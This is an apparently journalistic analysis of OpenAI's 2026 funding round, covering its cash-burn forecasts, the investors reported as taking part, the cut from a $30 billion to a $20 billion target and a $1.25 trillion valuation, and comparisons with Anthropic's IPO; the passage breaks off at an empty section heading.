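On 18 September the FT reported that OpenAI expected to burn almost $280 billion by the end of 2030. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Dey, 2026, *OpenAI expects to burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*). Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* gave the exact forecast as negative free cash flow of $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. Free cash flow is the cash a business brings in from its operations minus what it spends on equipment and buildings, so the $278 billion is what OpenAI expects to need beyond what its customers pay.

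Most of OpenAI's planned spending is on compute, the chips and data centers that train and run its models. In February it gave investors a target of about $600 billion in compute spending by 2030. A July presentation raised this to $856 billion but lowered projected cash burn to $278 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). If both versions cover the same years, OpenAI added $256 billion to its planned compute spending and still expected to burn less cash, so it must have raised its sales forecast, or cut its forecast for other costs, by more than that amount. Its cash forecast therefore probably depends on sales growing very quickly, which makes the shortfall in November's run rate more serious than it would be for a company with fixed spending plans.

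According to Deutscher, The Information reported in July that OpenAI had also signed contracts committing it to more than $665 billion of spending on chips and data centers. These commitments probably overlap with the compute plans, since much of the planned spending would go through such contracts, so adding the two would count some money twice. Some of the contracts may also run beyond 2030.

By December, OpenAI was on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure was roughly 80% above the earlier forecast, which must have been about $25 billion. The difference of about $20 billion was as much as OpenAI was trying to raise in the whole round.

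### How far $20 billion or $30 billion would go

| Measure of need | Amount | $20 billion covers | $30 billion covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash burn in 2026 | $45 billion | 5.3 months | 8 months |
| Cash burn in 2027 | $40 billion | 6 months | 9 months |
| Average burn, 2026 to 2030 | $278 billion over five years | 4.3 months | 6.5 months |
| February compute target | $600 billion | 3.3% | 5.0% |
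| Chip and data-center commitments | $665 billion | 3.0% | 4.5% |

Neither $30 billion nor $20 billion would finance OpenAI's plans, but either would be enough to delay the listing by the one or two quarters that one of Bloomberg's sources had mentioned. The $10 billion difference would cover less than three months of spending at the 2026 rate.

OpenAI was not about to run out of money either. Finance chief Sarah Friar had described the company as well capitalized in the week before the FT's October report, according to 鲍. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini in December that OpenAI had $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is available to spend, it covers the $40 billion that OpenAI expects to burn in 2027 and leaves $90 billion. The five-year forecast puts cash burn for 2028 to 2030 at $193 billion, or about $64 billion a year. At that rate, the money would last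 until roughly spring 2029. It would run out sooner if OpenAI kept overspending as it did in 2026, or if sales remained flat while payments on the computing contracts came due.

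## Which investors backed the round and which held back

OpenAI had cash in reserve but still sought buyers for up to $30 billion of shares, mostly among its existing investors. Over the autumn Bloomberg, CNBC, Reuters and the FT named nine investors that were considering the round. On 1 December the FT still expected six of them to take part: MGX, Coatue, SoftBank and the venture capital firms Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz.

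The FT reported on 30 October that some investors had reduced their commitments. Neither the FT nor the outlets that repeated the story named them, so their identities are not publicly known.

### The investors named in the press

The table takes Bloomberg's report of 5 October from Stanciuc, Reuters' report of 20 October from EconoTimes, and both the reports of 22 October and the FT's report of 30 October from Dina. The FT's report of 1 December comes from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*. The March column follows the list of backers that OpenAI published when that round closed.

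| Investor | March round | Reports on the autumn round | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGX and other UAE funds | MGX co-led | In talks, 5 October (Bloomberg); leading, 22 October (CNBC); probably the largest backers, 30 October (FT) | Leading |
| Coatue | Took part | Leading (CNBC) or in talks to co-lead (Bloomberg), 22 October; planning to invest, 30 October (FT) | Leading |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Co-led | In talks, 5 October (Bloomberg); planning to invest, 30 October (FT) | Planning to invest |
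| Sequoia Capital | Took part | Planning to invest, 30 October (FT) | Planning to invest |
| Founders Fund | Not named | Planning to invest, 30 October (FT) | Planning to invest |
| SoftBank | Co-led | In talks, 20 October (Reuters); likely participant, 1 December (FT) | Likely to invest |
| BlackRock | Took part | In talks, 5 October (Bloomberg) | Unknown |
| University of California endowment | Took part | In talks, 5 October (Bloomberg) | Unknown |
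| Thrive Capital | Took part | In talks, 5 October (Bloomberg) | Unknown |
| Microsoft | Took part | — | Unknown |
| Nvidia | Took part | — | Unknown |
| Amazon | Took part | — | Unknown |

A dash marks an investor that these reports don't connect with the round.

None of the twelve investors has the status "paid". About $11 billion had come in by early November, but a month later the FT still described MGX, Coatue and the others as expected participants and did not say which of them had paid.

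None of the investors confirmed anything. BlackRock and Thrive declined to comment on the early October talks, and MGX, Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California did not respond. After the FT's story on 30 October, Reuters got no immediate answer from MGX, Coatue, Sequoia or Andreessen Horowitz and could not reach Founders Fund. Reuters sent those requests outside business hours, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI seeks $20 billion after cutting funding target, FT says*, so the lack of replies doesn't mean much.

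### Who might have reduced their commitments

BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, may have held back. In early October OpenAI was talking to it and to the UAE funds about anchoring the round, but the FT's report at the end of the month did not name it. That omission is weak evidence, because the Milwaukee Sun presented four of the investors the FT named as examples of venture capital firms, and BlackRock is not one. The same applies to the University of California's endowment. Thrive Capital is a venture capital firm, so its absence is slightly stronger evidence, though the FT may have left it out.

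SoftBank was also missing from the investors named on 30 October, although Reuters had reported ten days earlier that it was in talks. On 1 December the FT listed it among the likely participants. Microsoft had likewise been a late addition to the March round.

An investor can also stay in the round but reduce its commitment, for example by promising $1 billion and then signing for $500 million. The FT's unnamed investors could therefore include firms that it listed as planning to invest. But BlackRock, Thrive and the University of California were only in talks when Bloomberg reported on them, and may never have made a commitment that they could reduce.

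The UAE funds might have reduced their investment too. If by early November they had paid the full $10 billion they were considering, the other investors, including Coatue, would have paid only about $1 billion combined. That seems too little for a group that included a co-lead investor, so the UAE funds had probably paid less than $10 billion by then. They may have cut the sum or agreed to pay in instalments, as SoftBank did in the March round. Or they may never have planned to invest $10 billion, which Bloomberg had reported only as an upper limit.

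OpenAI named 28 backers in March, and only eight of them appear in the autumn reports. The other 20 include Fidelity, Temasek, Blackstone and three of the firms that co-led the March round: TPG, D. E. Shaw Ventures and T. Rowe Price. OpenAI could have approached any of these 20 in September and received a smaller commitment than it wanted.

### What was missing compared with March

Investors other than Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank supplied only $12 billion of the March round. If that figure includes the more than $3 billion from individuals, Microsoft and 24 investment firms together put in less than $9 billion.

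In the autumn, almost all the investors named, apart from SoftBank, were from that group of 25. OpenAI was seeking up to $30 billion, more than three times what the whole group had paid seven months earlier. The UAE funds' $10 billion alone would have exceeded the group's entire March contribution, which included MGX's. Compared with that contribution, the first $11 billion was a fairly good result, and the original target was very ambitious for a round without Amazon and Nvidia.

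It isn't clear whether OpenAI asked Amazon, Nvidia or Microsoft to invest again. Amazon had only finished paying for its March shares in the summer. Stanciuc pointed out that Nvidia and Microsoft are partners of the autumn investors MGX and BlackRock in a $30 billion infrastructure vehicle. But that vehicle is separate from the OpenAI round, and the partnership doesn't show whether either company wanted more OpenAI shares.

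SoftBank's 1 October payment was part of the March round, although OpenAI was already looking for new investors by then. The payment brought SoftBank's total investment in OpenAI to $64.6 billion, according to 每经网. SoftBank had borrowed the money for the March round, so it would probably have needed new financing to invest again.

SoftBank still had a strong reason to want the round to succeed. At a $1.25 trillion valuation, its stake was worth almost $52 billion more than at the March valuation, and a failed round would put that gain in doubt. If SoftBank invested another $1 billion in shares it thought were 10% too expensive, it would overpay by $100 million to support a valuation that adds $52 billion to its existing stake.

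Other existing owners had the same incentive on a smaller scale. Founders Fund is the only one of the nine that OpenAI did not list in March, and it may have owned shares from an earlier deal. So the press named no investor that was certainly new to OpenAI. Purchases by existing owners at a $1.25 trillion valuation are weaker evidence that OpenAI is worth that much than the same purchases by outsiders would be.

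One financial adviser told the FT there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors, Faisal reported. That would be unusual for OpenAI, which has mostly raised more than it aimed for since the release of ChatGPT, according to Landymore. In the October 2025 staff share sale, employees held back, selling $6.6 billion of stock although OpenAI had allowed them to sell more than $10 billion. This may have been a sign of their confidence in the company, according to the Bloomberg reporting in Circuit's *OpenAI surges to $500 billion valuation in share sale*.

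### MGX and the UAE money

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX as a dedicated AI fund in 2023, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. Its founding partners are Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan chairs it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026) reported that MGX was aiming for more than $100 billion in assets. Stanciuc reported that MGX had raised close to $50 billion in 2026.

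MGX first invested in OpenAI in 2024. In 2025 it joined a round that valued the company at $300 billion and then bought shares from employees at a $500 billion valuation, according to Circuit. It also co-led the March 2026 round, so the autumn investment would be at least its fifth. MGX owns shares in Elon Musk's xAI and in Anthropic, whose February round it co-led.

The autumn deal with the UAE had two parts, which the press reported in stages:

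1. On 5 October Bloomberg reported that the UAE funds might invest up to $10 billion. At a pre-money valuation of $1.25 trillion, with $20 billion of new money in total, that would buy about 0.79% of OpenAI.
2. On 22 October one person told CNBC that OpenAI was also negotiating for more computing capacity from the UAE, alongside the investment.
3. On 30 October the FT reported that the deal would include an option for OpenAI to lease newly developed computing capacity in the region.

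An option gives OpenAI the right to lease the capacity but doesn't oblige it to. If OpenAI doesn't use the option, the owner has to find another customer. This is convenient for OpenAI, which has more than $665 billion of chip and data-center commitments, because the option adds nothing to that total until OpenAI uses it. The amount of capacity, the rent and the length of the lease are not public.

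### Why a supplier might pay more for the shares

An investor that also rents computing to OpenAI, as Amazon did in March, has a second source of profit, so it can afford to pay more for the shares.

Suppose a UAE investor pays $10 billion for its 0.79% stake but believes that OpenAI, including the new cash, is worth $1.14 trillion instead of $1.27 trillion. It would then value the shares at only about $9 billion, and a purely financial investor would refuse to buy them. But suppose OpenAI also rents a data center from the same investor for $2 billion a year over ten years, and the data center costs $1.8 billion a year to run. The profit of $200 million a year is worth about $1.3 billion today at a discount rate of 8%, which exceeds the $1 billion loss on the shares. The investor would gain overall as long as it thought OpenAI was worth at least $1.1 trillion.

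These figures are invented, and the result depends on three assumptions.

First, OpenAI has to take the lease. If there is only an even chance of that, the expected profit from the lease is about $670 million, and the investor can expect to lose money overall. Second, the lease must bring in profit that the investor wouldn't have earned anyway. When computing is scarce, the owner of a data center could rent it to somebody else at a similar price, so OpenAI's business would add little. Third, the same people have to benefit from both the shares and the rent. MGX is an investment fund, and the reports don't identify the owner of the new capacity. If the owner were G42 or another company with ties to the Abu Dhabi government, the arrangement could make sense for the emirate even if MGX's own return on the shares was poor.

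The option could also have pushed the valuation up or down. The UAE investors might have accepted a higher valuation because they expected rent, or OpenAI might equally have accepted a lower one because it wanted the computing power.

### The offering to wealthy individuals

According to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*, OpenAI planned to approach family offices as well as the wealthy individuals in its $1.25 trillion retail offering. Family offices are private firms that each manage the fortune of one or a few families. The article connected the plan with a wider pattern of the largest private technology companies turning to private wealth as institutions become more selective.

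The offering was meant to help fill the gap between the first close and the full target. Institutions had until 30 October to commit, and the FT expected the first close to bring in less than $20 billion. Individuals would then buy at the price the institutions had paid. About $11 billion had been secured, which left roughly $9 billion to raise. The reports give no separate target for individuals, and some of the $9 billion could still come from institutions.

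If individuals had invested about $3 billion again, as they did in March, the total would have reached about $14 billion. To raise the rest of the $20 billion from individuals alone, OpenAI would have needed almost three times as much from them as in March, at a price 47% higher.

A fixed price is simple and treats everyone alike, but it disadvantages later buyers if the market has fallen. According to Faisal, two investors told the FT that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment towards AI improved. If it listed at $1.1 trillion and issued no other shares first, someone who had bought in the autumn round would lose about 13%. Since Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, listed in November, investors have also been able to buy its shares and sell them on any trading day.

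Landymore reported that investors also complained to the FT about OpenAI's opaque finances and how fast it was using up cash. The lack of information is probably a bigger problem for individuals, because someone buying through a bank usually has to rely on what the bank passes on, while a group considering a $10 billion investment can insist on seeing detailed accounts.

OpenAI told the FT that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying, and it had told investors that it expected revenue to triple from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027. The $1.25 trillion valuation is about 12 times the 2027 forecast, so an investor who trusted the forecast could reasonably accept the price.

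The adviser who mentioned the arm twisting also told the FT that not one wealthy client had expressed interest in the round. Landymore described this person as an adviser to high net worth investors. This is one adviser's experience, and the adviser may have only a few clients, who may be more cautious than most or already own OpenAI shares. It is also unclear whether any of them had received a formal offer. The March sale shows that billions of dollars were available from individuals when the price was lower and the market was stronger. The adviser's account of the clients' lack of interest is also more reliable than the claim about pressure on existing investors, which the adviser may know about only second-hand.

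## Why the target fell from $30 billion to $20 billion

OpenAI lowered its target because investors had promised far less than $30 billion by its deadline. Reporters and their sources blamed the shortfall on the price, OpenAI's finances, the stock market and Anthropic.

### From the request for signatures to the deadline

On Thursday 22 October, OpenAI asked investors to sign by the end of the following week, which gave them eight days. It had already lowered the price to $1.25 trillion and left the final size open. The reported target had also changed from a minimum to a maximum. Bloomberg's sources had said "at least" $30 billion in September, as The Straits Times reported, while CNBC's sources now said "up to" $30 billion. The change may only reflect the outlets' different sources, but OpenAI would also have changed its wording this way if it was no longer sure of raising the money.

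Anthropic made its IPO filing public on Monday 26 October and planned to list in November. Technology shares were falling at the time. Kommersant's *OpenAI привлекла лишь $11 млрд из целевых $30 млрд* (2026), a Russian summary of a WSJ report, linked the sell-off to weak results from Google, Amazon and Intel. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 12% on Thursday 29 October after its results, according to Dina. On Friday 30 October, the deadline for investors to commit, the Nasdaq fell 2.9% and closed 7.8% below its record close of 6 October. This implies that more than a third of the decline from the record came that day.

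The Nasdaq 100 fell 3.5% that Friday, according to Sina's *一片下跌声中，OpenAI大幅削减融资金额，从300亿降到200亿* (2026), a Chinese account that closely matches the FT's report.

The FT reported the same day that OpenAI had cut its target from $30 billion to about $20 billion and that some investors had reduced their commitments. The WSJ reported that OpenAI had raised less than half of the original target, and Kommersant gave the amount as $11 billion. Commitments were due that day, so the amount "raised" is probably what investors had promised rather than what they had paid.

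The $11 billion was 37% of the old target and 55% of the new one. Sina reported that one person familiar with the round expected the sale to wealthy individuals to bring the total to around $20 billion. Sina also listed SoftBank among the investors planning to take part, although other accounts of the FT's report omit SoftBank.

### Doubts about the price

Some investors were reluctant well before the deadline. Morgan Stanley and Dragoneer, a San Francisco technology fund, had offered OpenAI shares to the bank's wealthy clients at a pre-money valuation of $1.4 trillion. The response was noticeably weaker than in the past, according to Sina. One person said that clients had scrambled for shares every time before, but nobody was doing so now. Investors also objected to that valuation, according to the FT's documents.

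This explanation fits the timing of the price cut, which OpenAI made before the worst of the sell-off, but it is less convincing as a reason for the smaller target. A 10.7% lower share price should have attracted more money, but some investors reduced their commitments.

OpenAI's price of $1.25 trillion may still have been too high for investors, who had reportedly proposed $1.2 trillion in mid-September. At the end of October, the Nasdaq was 7.8% below its record close of 6 October, so it had fallen by at most that much since the proposal. If those investors had lowered their offer by the full 7.8%, it would have been about $1.11 trillion, and OpenAI's price would have been 13% higher.

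A price cut can also put off buyers, who learn that others refused the old price and may wait for another cut. OpenAI irritated some backers by describing the reduction in its valuation as a benefit, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, an account of the FT's December report.

Some investors had already bought so much OpenAI stock that they were struggling to absorb more, according to Sina. Many funds limit how much they can hold in one company, and a rising valuation can push a holding past that limit even if the fund buys nothing. Suppose a $10 billion fund owned $800 million of OpenAI shares at the March price and could not buy more once its holding reached 10% of its assets. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, its shares would be worth about $1.17 billion, or 11.3% of the fund, so it could not buy any more.

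### Opaque accounts and high spending

Kitson reported that critics also questioned OpenAI's ambiguous annualized figures and its non-binding spending commitments. Non-binding commitments let OpenAI spend less if money runs short, but they also make it harder for investors to estimate how much cash the company will need and how much computing capacity it will have to support its sales forecast.

The timing is consistent with this explanation. The FT reported the $50 billion revenue figure on 8 October, two weeks before the price cut became public. Investors who trusted the numbers less after that could have asked for a lower price, committed less money, or both, so this explanation could account for the price cut and the lower fundraising target.

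However, most of these complaints appeared in the press only in December, when the round was already late. People asked why a sale went badly may give reasons that mattered less to them when they decided.

OpenAI did not present its third-quarter results until eleven days after the deadline, so its operating loss for that quarter also came too late to explain the lower target. The loss, covered in December, was about $13.5 billion, or $4.5 billion a month, which was larger than all of Anthropic's losses since its founding, according to Kitson. (The comparison is presumably with operating losses, because net losses can include large accounting charges.) Some investors argued that the two companies should therefore not be valued in the same way.

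High spending also does not explain why investors became more cautious in the autumn. OpenAI was already losing billions of dollars when it raised $122 billion in March, and its revenue grew much faster in the third quarter than in the second. These losses may have mattered more because the shares now cost 47% more, or because investors could compare OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's accounts.

### The fall in AI stocks

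OpenAI's valuation stayed at $1.25 trillion while the share prices of listed technology companies changed every day. When those share prices fell, OpenAI became relatively more expensive. If comparable shares fall 7.8%, an investor can buy 8.5% more of them for the same money, but no more OpenAI shares. The listed shares are also easy to sell if the investor changes their mind.

A fall in the market also lowers the price at which OpenAI could expect to list, and so the profit buyers can hope for. The table starts from a listing value of $1.5 trillion and lowers it by the falls in the Nasdaq and Alphabet. It assumes OpenAI raises $30 billion and issues no other shares before the listing.

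| Value at listing | Return if bought at $1.4 trillion | Return if bought at $1.25 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | 4.9% | 17.2% |
| $1.383 trillion (7.8% lower) | −3.3% | 8.0% |
| $1.32 trillion (12% lower) | −7.7% | 3.1% |

A 7.8% fall in the expected listing value would cut the return at the October price by more than half. An investor willing to commit on 22 October could reasonably have committed less on 30 October, even without learning anything new about OpenAI.

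Falling markets can also leave funds with less room to buy. A fund's listed shares lose value while its OpenAI stake stays at the last agreed price, so the stake becomes a larger percentage of the fund.

An account from one of OpenAI's backers supports this explanation. According to Sina, the backer said that the fundraising began when AI deals were hot and that the market's sudden reversal came as a surprise. The WSJ also attributed the poor result to cooling interest in AI and greater investor caution, Kommersant reported. Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*, described investors as worried about the industry's heavy debts and lack of a clear path to profit. Such worries would have affected OpenAI directly, because it planned to spend far more on computing than it earned.

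Of the four explanations, the market sell-off best fits the timing of the smaller target. It explains the price cut much less well, because the cut came before the worst of the sell-off.

The size of the shortfall is another problem. If OpenAI had cut its September price in line with the Nasdaq's 7.8% decline, it would have asked for $1.29 trillion, but it asked for $1.25 trillion, about 3% less. Its shares were therefore slightly cheaper relative to the index on 30 October than at the market's peak, yet commitments were still $19 billion short. The index may understate how far AI companies' shares fell, since Alphabet's dropped 12%. But investors were still willing to put very large sums into an AI company in November, when Anthropic went ahead with a flotation that Kitson called the largest in history, although at a lower price than it had first expected.

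### Competition from Anthropic

OpenAI wanted to close its round before Anthropic listed because the two companies draw on similar investors, according to Reuters reporting that Dina cited. A fund with $1 billion to spend on AI companies could wait a few weeks, see what the public paid for Anthropic, and then choose between the two.

Sina reported that some investors said they preferred to wait. They ran little risk of paying more later, because OpenAI planned to sell shares to wealthy individuals at the same price afterward, which suggested that it had no plans to raise the price soon. OpenAI might even have to lower its price again if Anthropic's listing disappointed. A very successful listing would make OpenAI's shares look cheap, though investors who waited might not get any. OpenAI's deadline fell before the listing, so it was asking investors to decide before they knew how the listing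 would go.

Anthropic's filing also made comparisons easier. A US prospectus must include audited annual accounts and usually includes unaudited results for recent quarters. OpenAI's draft prospectus was still confidential, so its investors had to rely on the documents it chose to show them.

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, to $11.6 billion, while OpenAI's rose about 18% to $6.7 billion, Kommersant reported. Part of the difference came from Anthropic's gross accounting, which counts cloud partners' share of sales as revenue. But even if Anthropic had made every sale through a cloud partner and deducted a 16% share, its revenue would have been about $9.7 billion, still 45% more than OpenAI's.

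Sina reported that Anthropic was expected to list at $1.5 trillion or more. A $1.5 trillion valuation would have been about 38 times Anthropic's annualized second-quarter revenue after subtracting the partners' 16%. OpenAI's multiple for the same quarter was 47 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. To match Anthropic's multiple, OpenAI would have had to lower its valuation to about $1.03 trillion.

OpenAI's revenue grew almost 50% in the third quarter, faster than Anthropic's. Anthropic's revenue grew 45%, to $16.8 billion, according to SiliconANGLE coverage linked in *OpenAI closing on $30B 'bridge' funding round* (Wheatley, 2026). That coverage appeared on 14 October, but OpenAI did not present its full third-quarter results until November, so at the deadline investors may have known more about Anthropic's recent growth than about OpenAI's.

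Anthropic's filing came four days before the deadline, so it could have led some investors to reduce their commitments. But the listing was no surprise. Tangermann reported that Sarah Friar had told OpenAI's staff in August that Anthropic might go public as early as September. Investors could have decided to save money for Anthropic long before 26 October. Competition from Anthropic therefore explains weak demand throughout the autumn better than it explains a sudden change in the last week.

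OpenAI and Anthropic also don't compete equally for every investor. Venture capital firms usually buy shares in private companies and rarely put much into an IPO. Large asset managers and wealthy individuals are more likely to choose between private OpenAI shares and public Anthropic shares. Competition from Anthropic would therefore explain a shortfall from asset managers and wealthy individuals better than one from venture capital firms.

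Altman ruled out a 2026 IPO for OpenAI on 11 September, before Anthropic had published its filing. Kitson is therefore wrong to present the postponement as a result of Anthropic's IPO.

The effects of Anthropic's IPO and of the falling market are hard to separate. Jimmy Chang, chief investment officer of the Rockefeller family office, which had positions in both Anthropic and OpenAI, thought that uncertainty about their listings was holding down US stocks. According to Sina, he said the market needed a successful IPO. If Chang was right, Anthropic's approaching IPO hurt OpenAI both by competing for investors' money and by adding to the nervousness that pushed share prices down.

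### The "opportunistic" round

People close to the deal described the round more favorably, calling it "opportunistic". According to Wheatley, UAE investors had approached OpenAI in September to propose it. On this view, OpenAI had no fixed need for $30 billion, so raising $20 billion would not be much of a failure.

OpenAI's finances partly support this, because the company did not need the new money to pay its bills that winter. The UAE investors may well also have approached OpenAI first. But they were considering at most $10 billion, so OpenAI still had to persuade others to buy at least $20 billion of a $30 billion round.

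OpenAI's behaviour in October is harder to reconcile with the word "opportunistic". A company that sells shares only because the terms are attractive can stop when the terms get worse. OpenAI lowered its price by $150 billion, set a deadline, and then told shareholders that it would seek more money from family offices and wealthy individuals in the coming weeks. According to Sina, it had also marketed the round as investors' last chance to buy before its IPO, which it would have had less need to do if it were merely accepting offers.

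OpenAI also had few cheap alternatives. Kitson noted that it has no official credit rating, which makes affordable loans harder to get. It could have managed without this round, but it would still need a great deal of outside money later for its computing plans.

### How much money was missing before the last week?

Between 22 and 30 October, OpenAI kept its price at $1.25 trillion, and investors are not known to have received any new accounts of its finances. In the same period, share prices fell and Anthropic published its filing, so these are the most likely reasons investors reduced commitments they had already made.

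They probably do not account for the whole $19 billion shortfall. That would require investors to have promised the full $30 billion by 22 October and then withdrawn nearly two-thirds of it in eight days. More likely, OpenAI never had commitments for a large part of the money. The weak response at $1.4 trillion, the change from "at least" to "up to" $30 billion and the unsettled size of the round all support this explanation, though CNBC's report of a nearly finished deal suggests that OpenAI had found a substantial amount by then.

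The explanation depends on how much investors had promised by 22 October, which is not known. If the total was $25 billion, they withdrew $14 billion in the last week, and the sell-off and Anthropic's filing probably caused most of the shortfall. If it was $15 billion, they withdrew only $4 billion, and OpenAI was already $15 billion short of its $30 billion target before the worst of the sell-off. The likelier causes of that earlier gap are the price, doubts about OpenAI's accounts, and funds already owning enough of its shares.

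## What OpenAI had raised by early December

On Friday 6 November, a week after the deadline for commitments, investors wired $11 billion to OpenAI at the $1.25 trillion valuation. Deutscher reported that Bloomberg's sources did not name the investors and that OpenAI could still raise up to $9 billion more in the following weeks.

The first close raised $11 billion, which was 37% of the September target and 55% of the October one. At the agreed price, that buys about 0.87% of the company.

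The WSJ had already reported a total of $11 billion on 30 October, when investors had probably only promised most of it. If so, they paid it within a week, and few others joined them in that time.

Finance chief Sarah Friar had publicly confirmed part of this by 8 November, saying that the round was still open and valued OpenAI at nearly 50% above its March valuation, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March* (2026). Her remark fits the leaked valuation of $1.25 trillion but not September's $1.4 trillion.

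### $11 billion or $15 billion

A higher total began to circulate on 12 November, six days after the first close. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026) reproduced a post from that day by Wall St. Engine, a financial news account on X, which credited the $15 billion figure to CNBC. Kalshi, a prediction market company, posted the same number four minutes later without naming a source, so both posts probably came from one CNBC report. But on 1 December the FT put the total at about $11 billion, according to Faisal. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) gave the same amount the next day.

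| Date | Total | What it probably counts | Outlet | Share of $30 billion | Share of $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October | $11 billion | Promises | WSJ | 37% | 55% |
| 6 November | $11 billion | Money received | Bloomberg | 37% | 55% |
| 12 November | $15 billion | Unclear | CNBC, according to a post on X | 50% | 75% |
| 1 December | about $11 billion | The first close | FT | 37% | 55% |

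The two totals may count different things. Faisal wrote that OpenAI had secured about $11 billion "in a first close", so investors could have promised or paid another $4 billion afterwards, and CNBC may have included that money. Alternatively, $4 billion of promises may have later fallen through, or the higher number may have been a mistake. Neither post on X explains what the $15 billion covers.

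The $11 billion figure is better supported. Bloomberg tied it to payments on a particular day. The FT, which had six sources for its article, repeated it almost three weeks after the posts about CNBC's figure. If CNBC was right, OpenAI needed only another $5 billion to reach its lower target, rather than $9 billion.

24/7 Wall St. also treated the round as finished, which was premature. Four days later Friar said that OpenAI was still closing it.

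### An "unplanned" round

Friar made that remark on 16 November at an event held by the news site Semafor in Silicon Valley. Friar called the round unplanned and opportunistic, and said it began after a well-known publication wrongly reported that OpenAI was raising money. Investors read the story and got in touch, according to *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO* (Dina, 2026).

This is a more specific version of what people close to the deal had been telling reporters since September. It could be true if the UAE funds that reportedly proposed the round called OpenAI after reading the first stories on 15 September. But the FT's sources would then have to have been wrong that talks were already under way.

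Friar's explanation also covers only the start of the round. Even if OpenAI had no plan that summer, the October cuts changed an existing one.

Altman told the same audience that investors were bullish about AI but journalists were sceptical. An interviewer asked whether OpenAI might end up like Lyft, the ride-hailing company that listed before Uber in 2019 and later fell far behind it. The comparison is a little odd, because Anthropic was about to list before OpenAI. Altman said he was not worried. Friar thought Anthropic's listing would be good for OpenAI.

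### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, and the shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The company had expected to charge between $70 and $78, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026). Strong demand led it to increase the offering from 825 million to 980 million shares. At $83 each, the extra 155 million shares were worth $12.9 billion, more than OpenAI's entire first close.

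In their accounts of the FT's December report, Landymore wrote that Anthropic raised $81 billion, while Faisal put it at more than $100 billion. Landymore's figure covers only the IPO, where 980 million shares at $83 each come to $81.3 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) gives the same total. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) reaches $107 billion by adding a private placement, a sale of shares directly to selected investors, which would be worth about $26 billion. Faisal's figure probably includes the placement too.

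Anthropic did not receive all of the $81.3 billion. Existing shareholders sold about 24 million of the shares and collected roughly $2 billion.

Some investors had once expected Anthropic to be valued at $2 trillion, and the FT reported that the lower result of $1.5 trillion made OpenAI's price harder to defend. But expectations had fallen a long way before Anthropic's listing. According to Deutscher, the WSJ reported in early November that one Anthropic shareholder had suggested a valuation closer to $1 trillion. The result was a success compared with Anthropic's own price range, which implied a valuation of about $1.27 trillion to $1.41 trillion.

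The bottom of the range was awkward for OpenAI because it nearly matched OpenAI's $1.25 trillion. In the third quarter, Anthropic had 68% more revenue than OpenAI, although it counts sales more generously, and its operating loss was about $567 million, roughly 4% of OpenAI's.

### A rival with a daily price

From 19 November, investors who thought OpenAI was too expensive could compare its valuation with the daily market value of its closest rival. Until then, they had only forecasts and old private funding rounds to compare it with.

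The table shows how much that comparison can vary. The last column shows what OpenAI would be worth at Anthropic's multiple of revenue, using annualized third-quarter sales for both. The calculation deducts the cloud partners' 16% from all of Anthropic's revenue, which favors OpenAI. Without the deduction, each figure would be 16% lower.

| Date | Anthropic share price | Anthropic's valuation | OpenAI at the same multiple |
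|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November (offer price) | $83 | $1.50 trillion | $1.06 trillion |
| 19 November (close) | $97.17 | $1.76 trillion | $1.24 trillion |
| About 24 November | about $82 | $1.48 trillion | $1.05 trillion |
| 1 December | just over $110 | $1.99 trillion | $1.41 trillion |

The closing price comes from Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), and the two later prices come from Pejic. The valuations are proportional to the share price, based on $1.5 trillion at $83 a share.

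By this measure, OpenAI's $1.25 trillion valuation was about right on the first day of trading, 19% too high the following week and 11% too low a week after that. OpenAI could not easily have adjusted its price to match these swings, because buyers who had already paid would have objected if it charged later buyers less.

By 1 December, Anthropic was worth almost the $2 trillion that investors had first expected. This weakens the FT's point about the disappointing IPO price, and it should have helped OpenAI. It may not have helped much, partly because investors usually want a discount on shares that are hard to sell. A 20% discount would reduce the $1.41 trillion in the table to $1.13 trillion, still below OpenAI's price. At Anthropic's offer price, the same discount would put OpenAI at about $850 billion, almost exactly its March valuation.

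A revenue multiple also leaves out losses and growth. An investor who expected OpenAI to keep losing more than a dollar for each dollar of sales would have wanted a larger discount.

The IPO also took four times as much money from investors as OpenAI wanted for its entire round. Pejic attributed part of Anthropic's recovery to its inclusion in an MSCI index of large companies. Funds that track such an index have to buy shares of every company in it, so some investors now own Anthropic shares without having chosen them. OpenAI has no similar source of demand while it stays private.

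Still, investors bought more Anthropic shares than the company had first offered, at a higher price than it had asked, in the same month that OpenAI was short of buyers. This suggests that OpenAI's shortage had more to do with its own price and finances than with a general fall in demand for AI shares.

### The longer window

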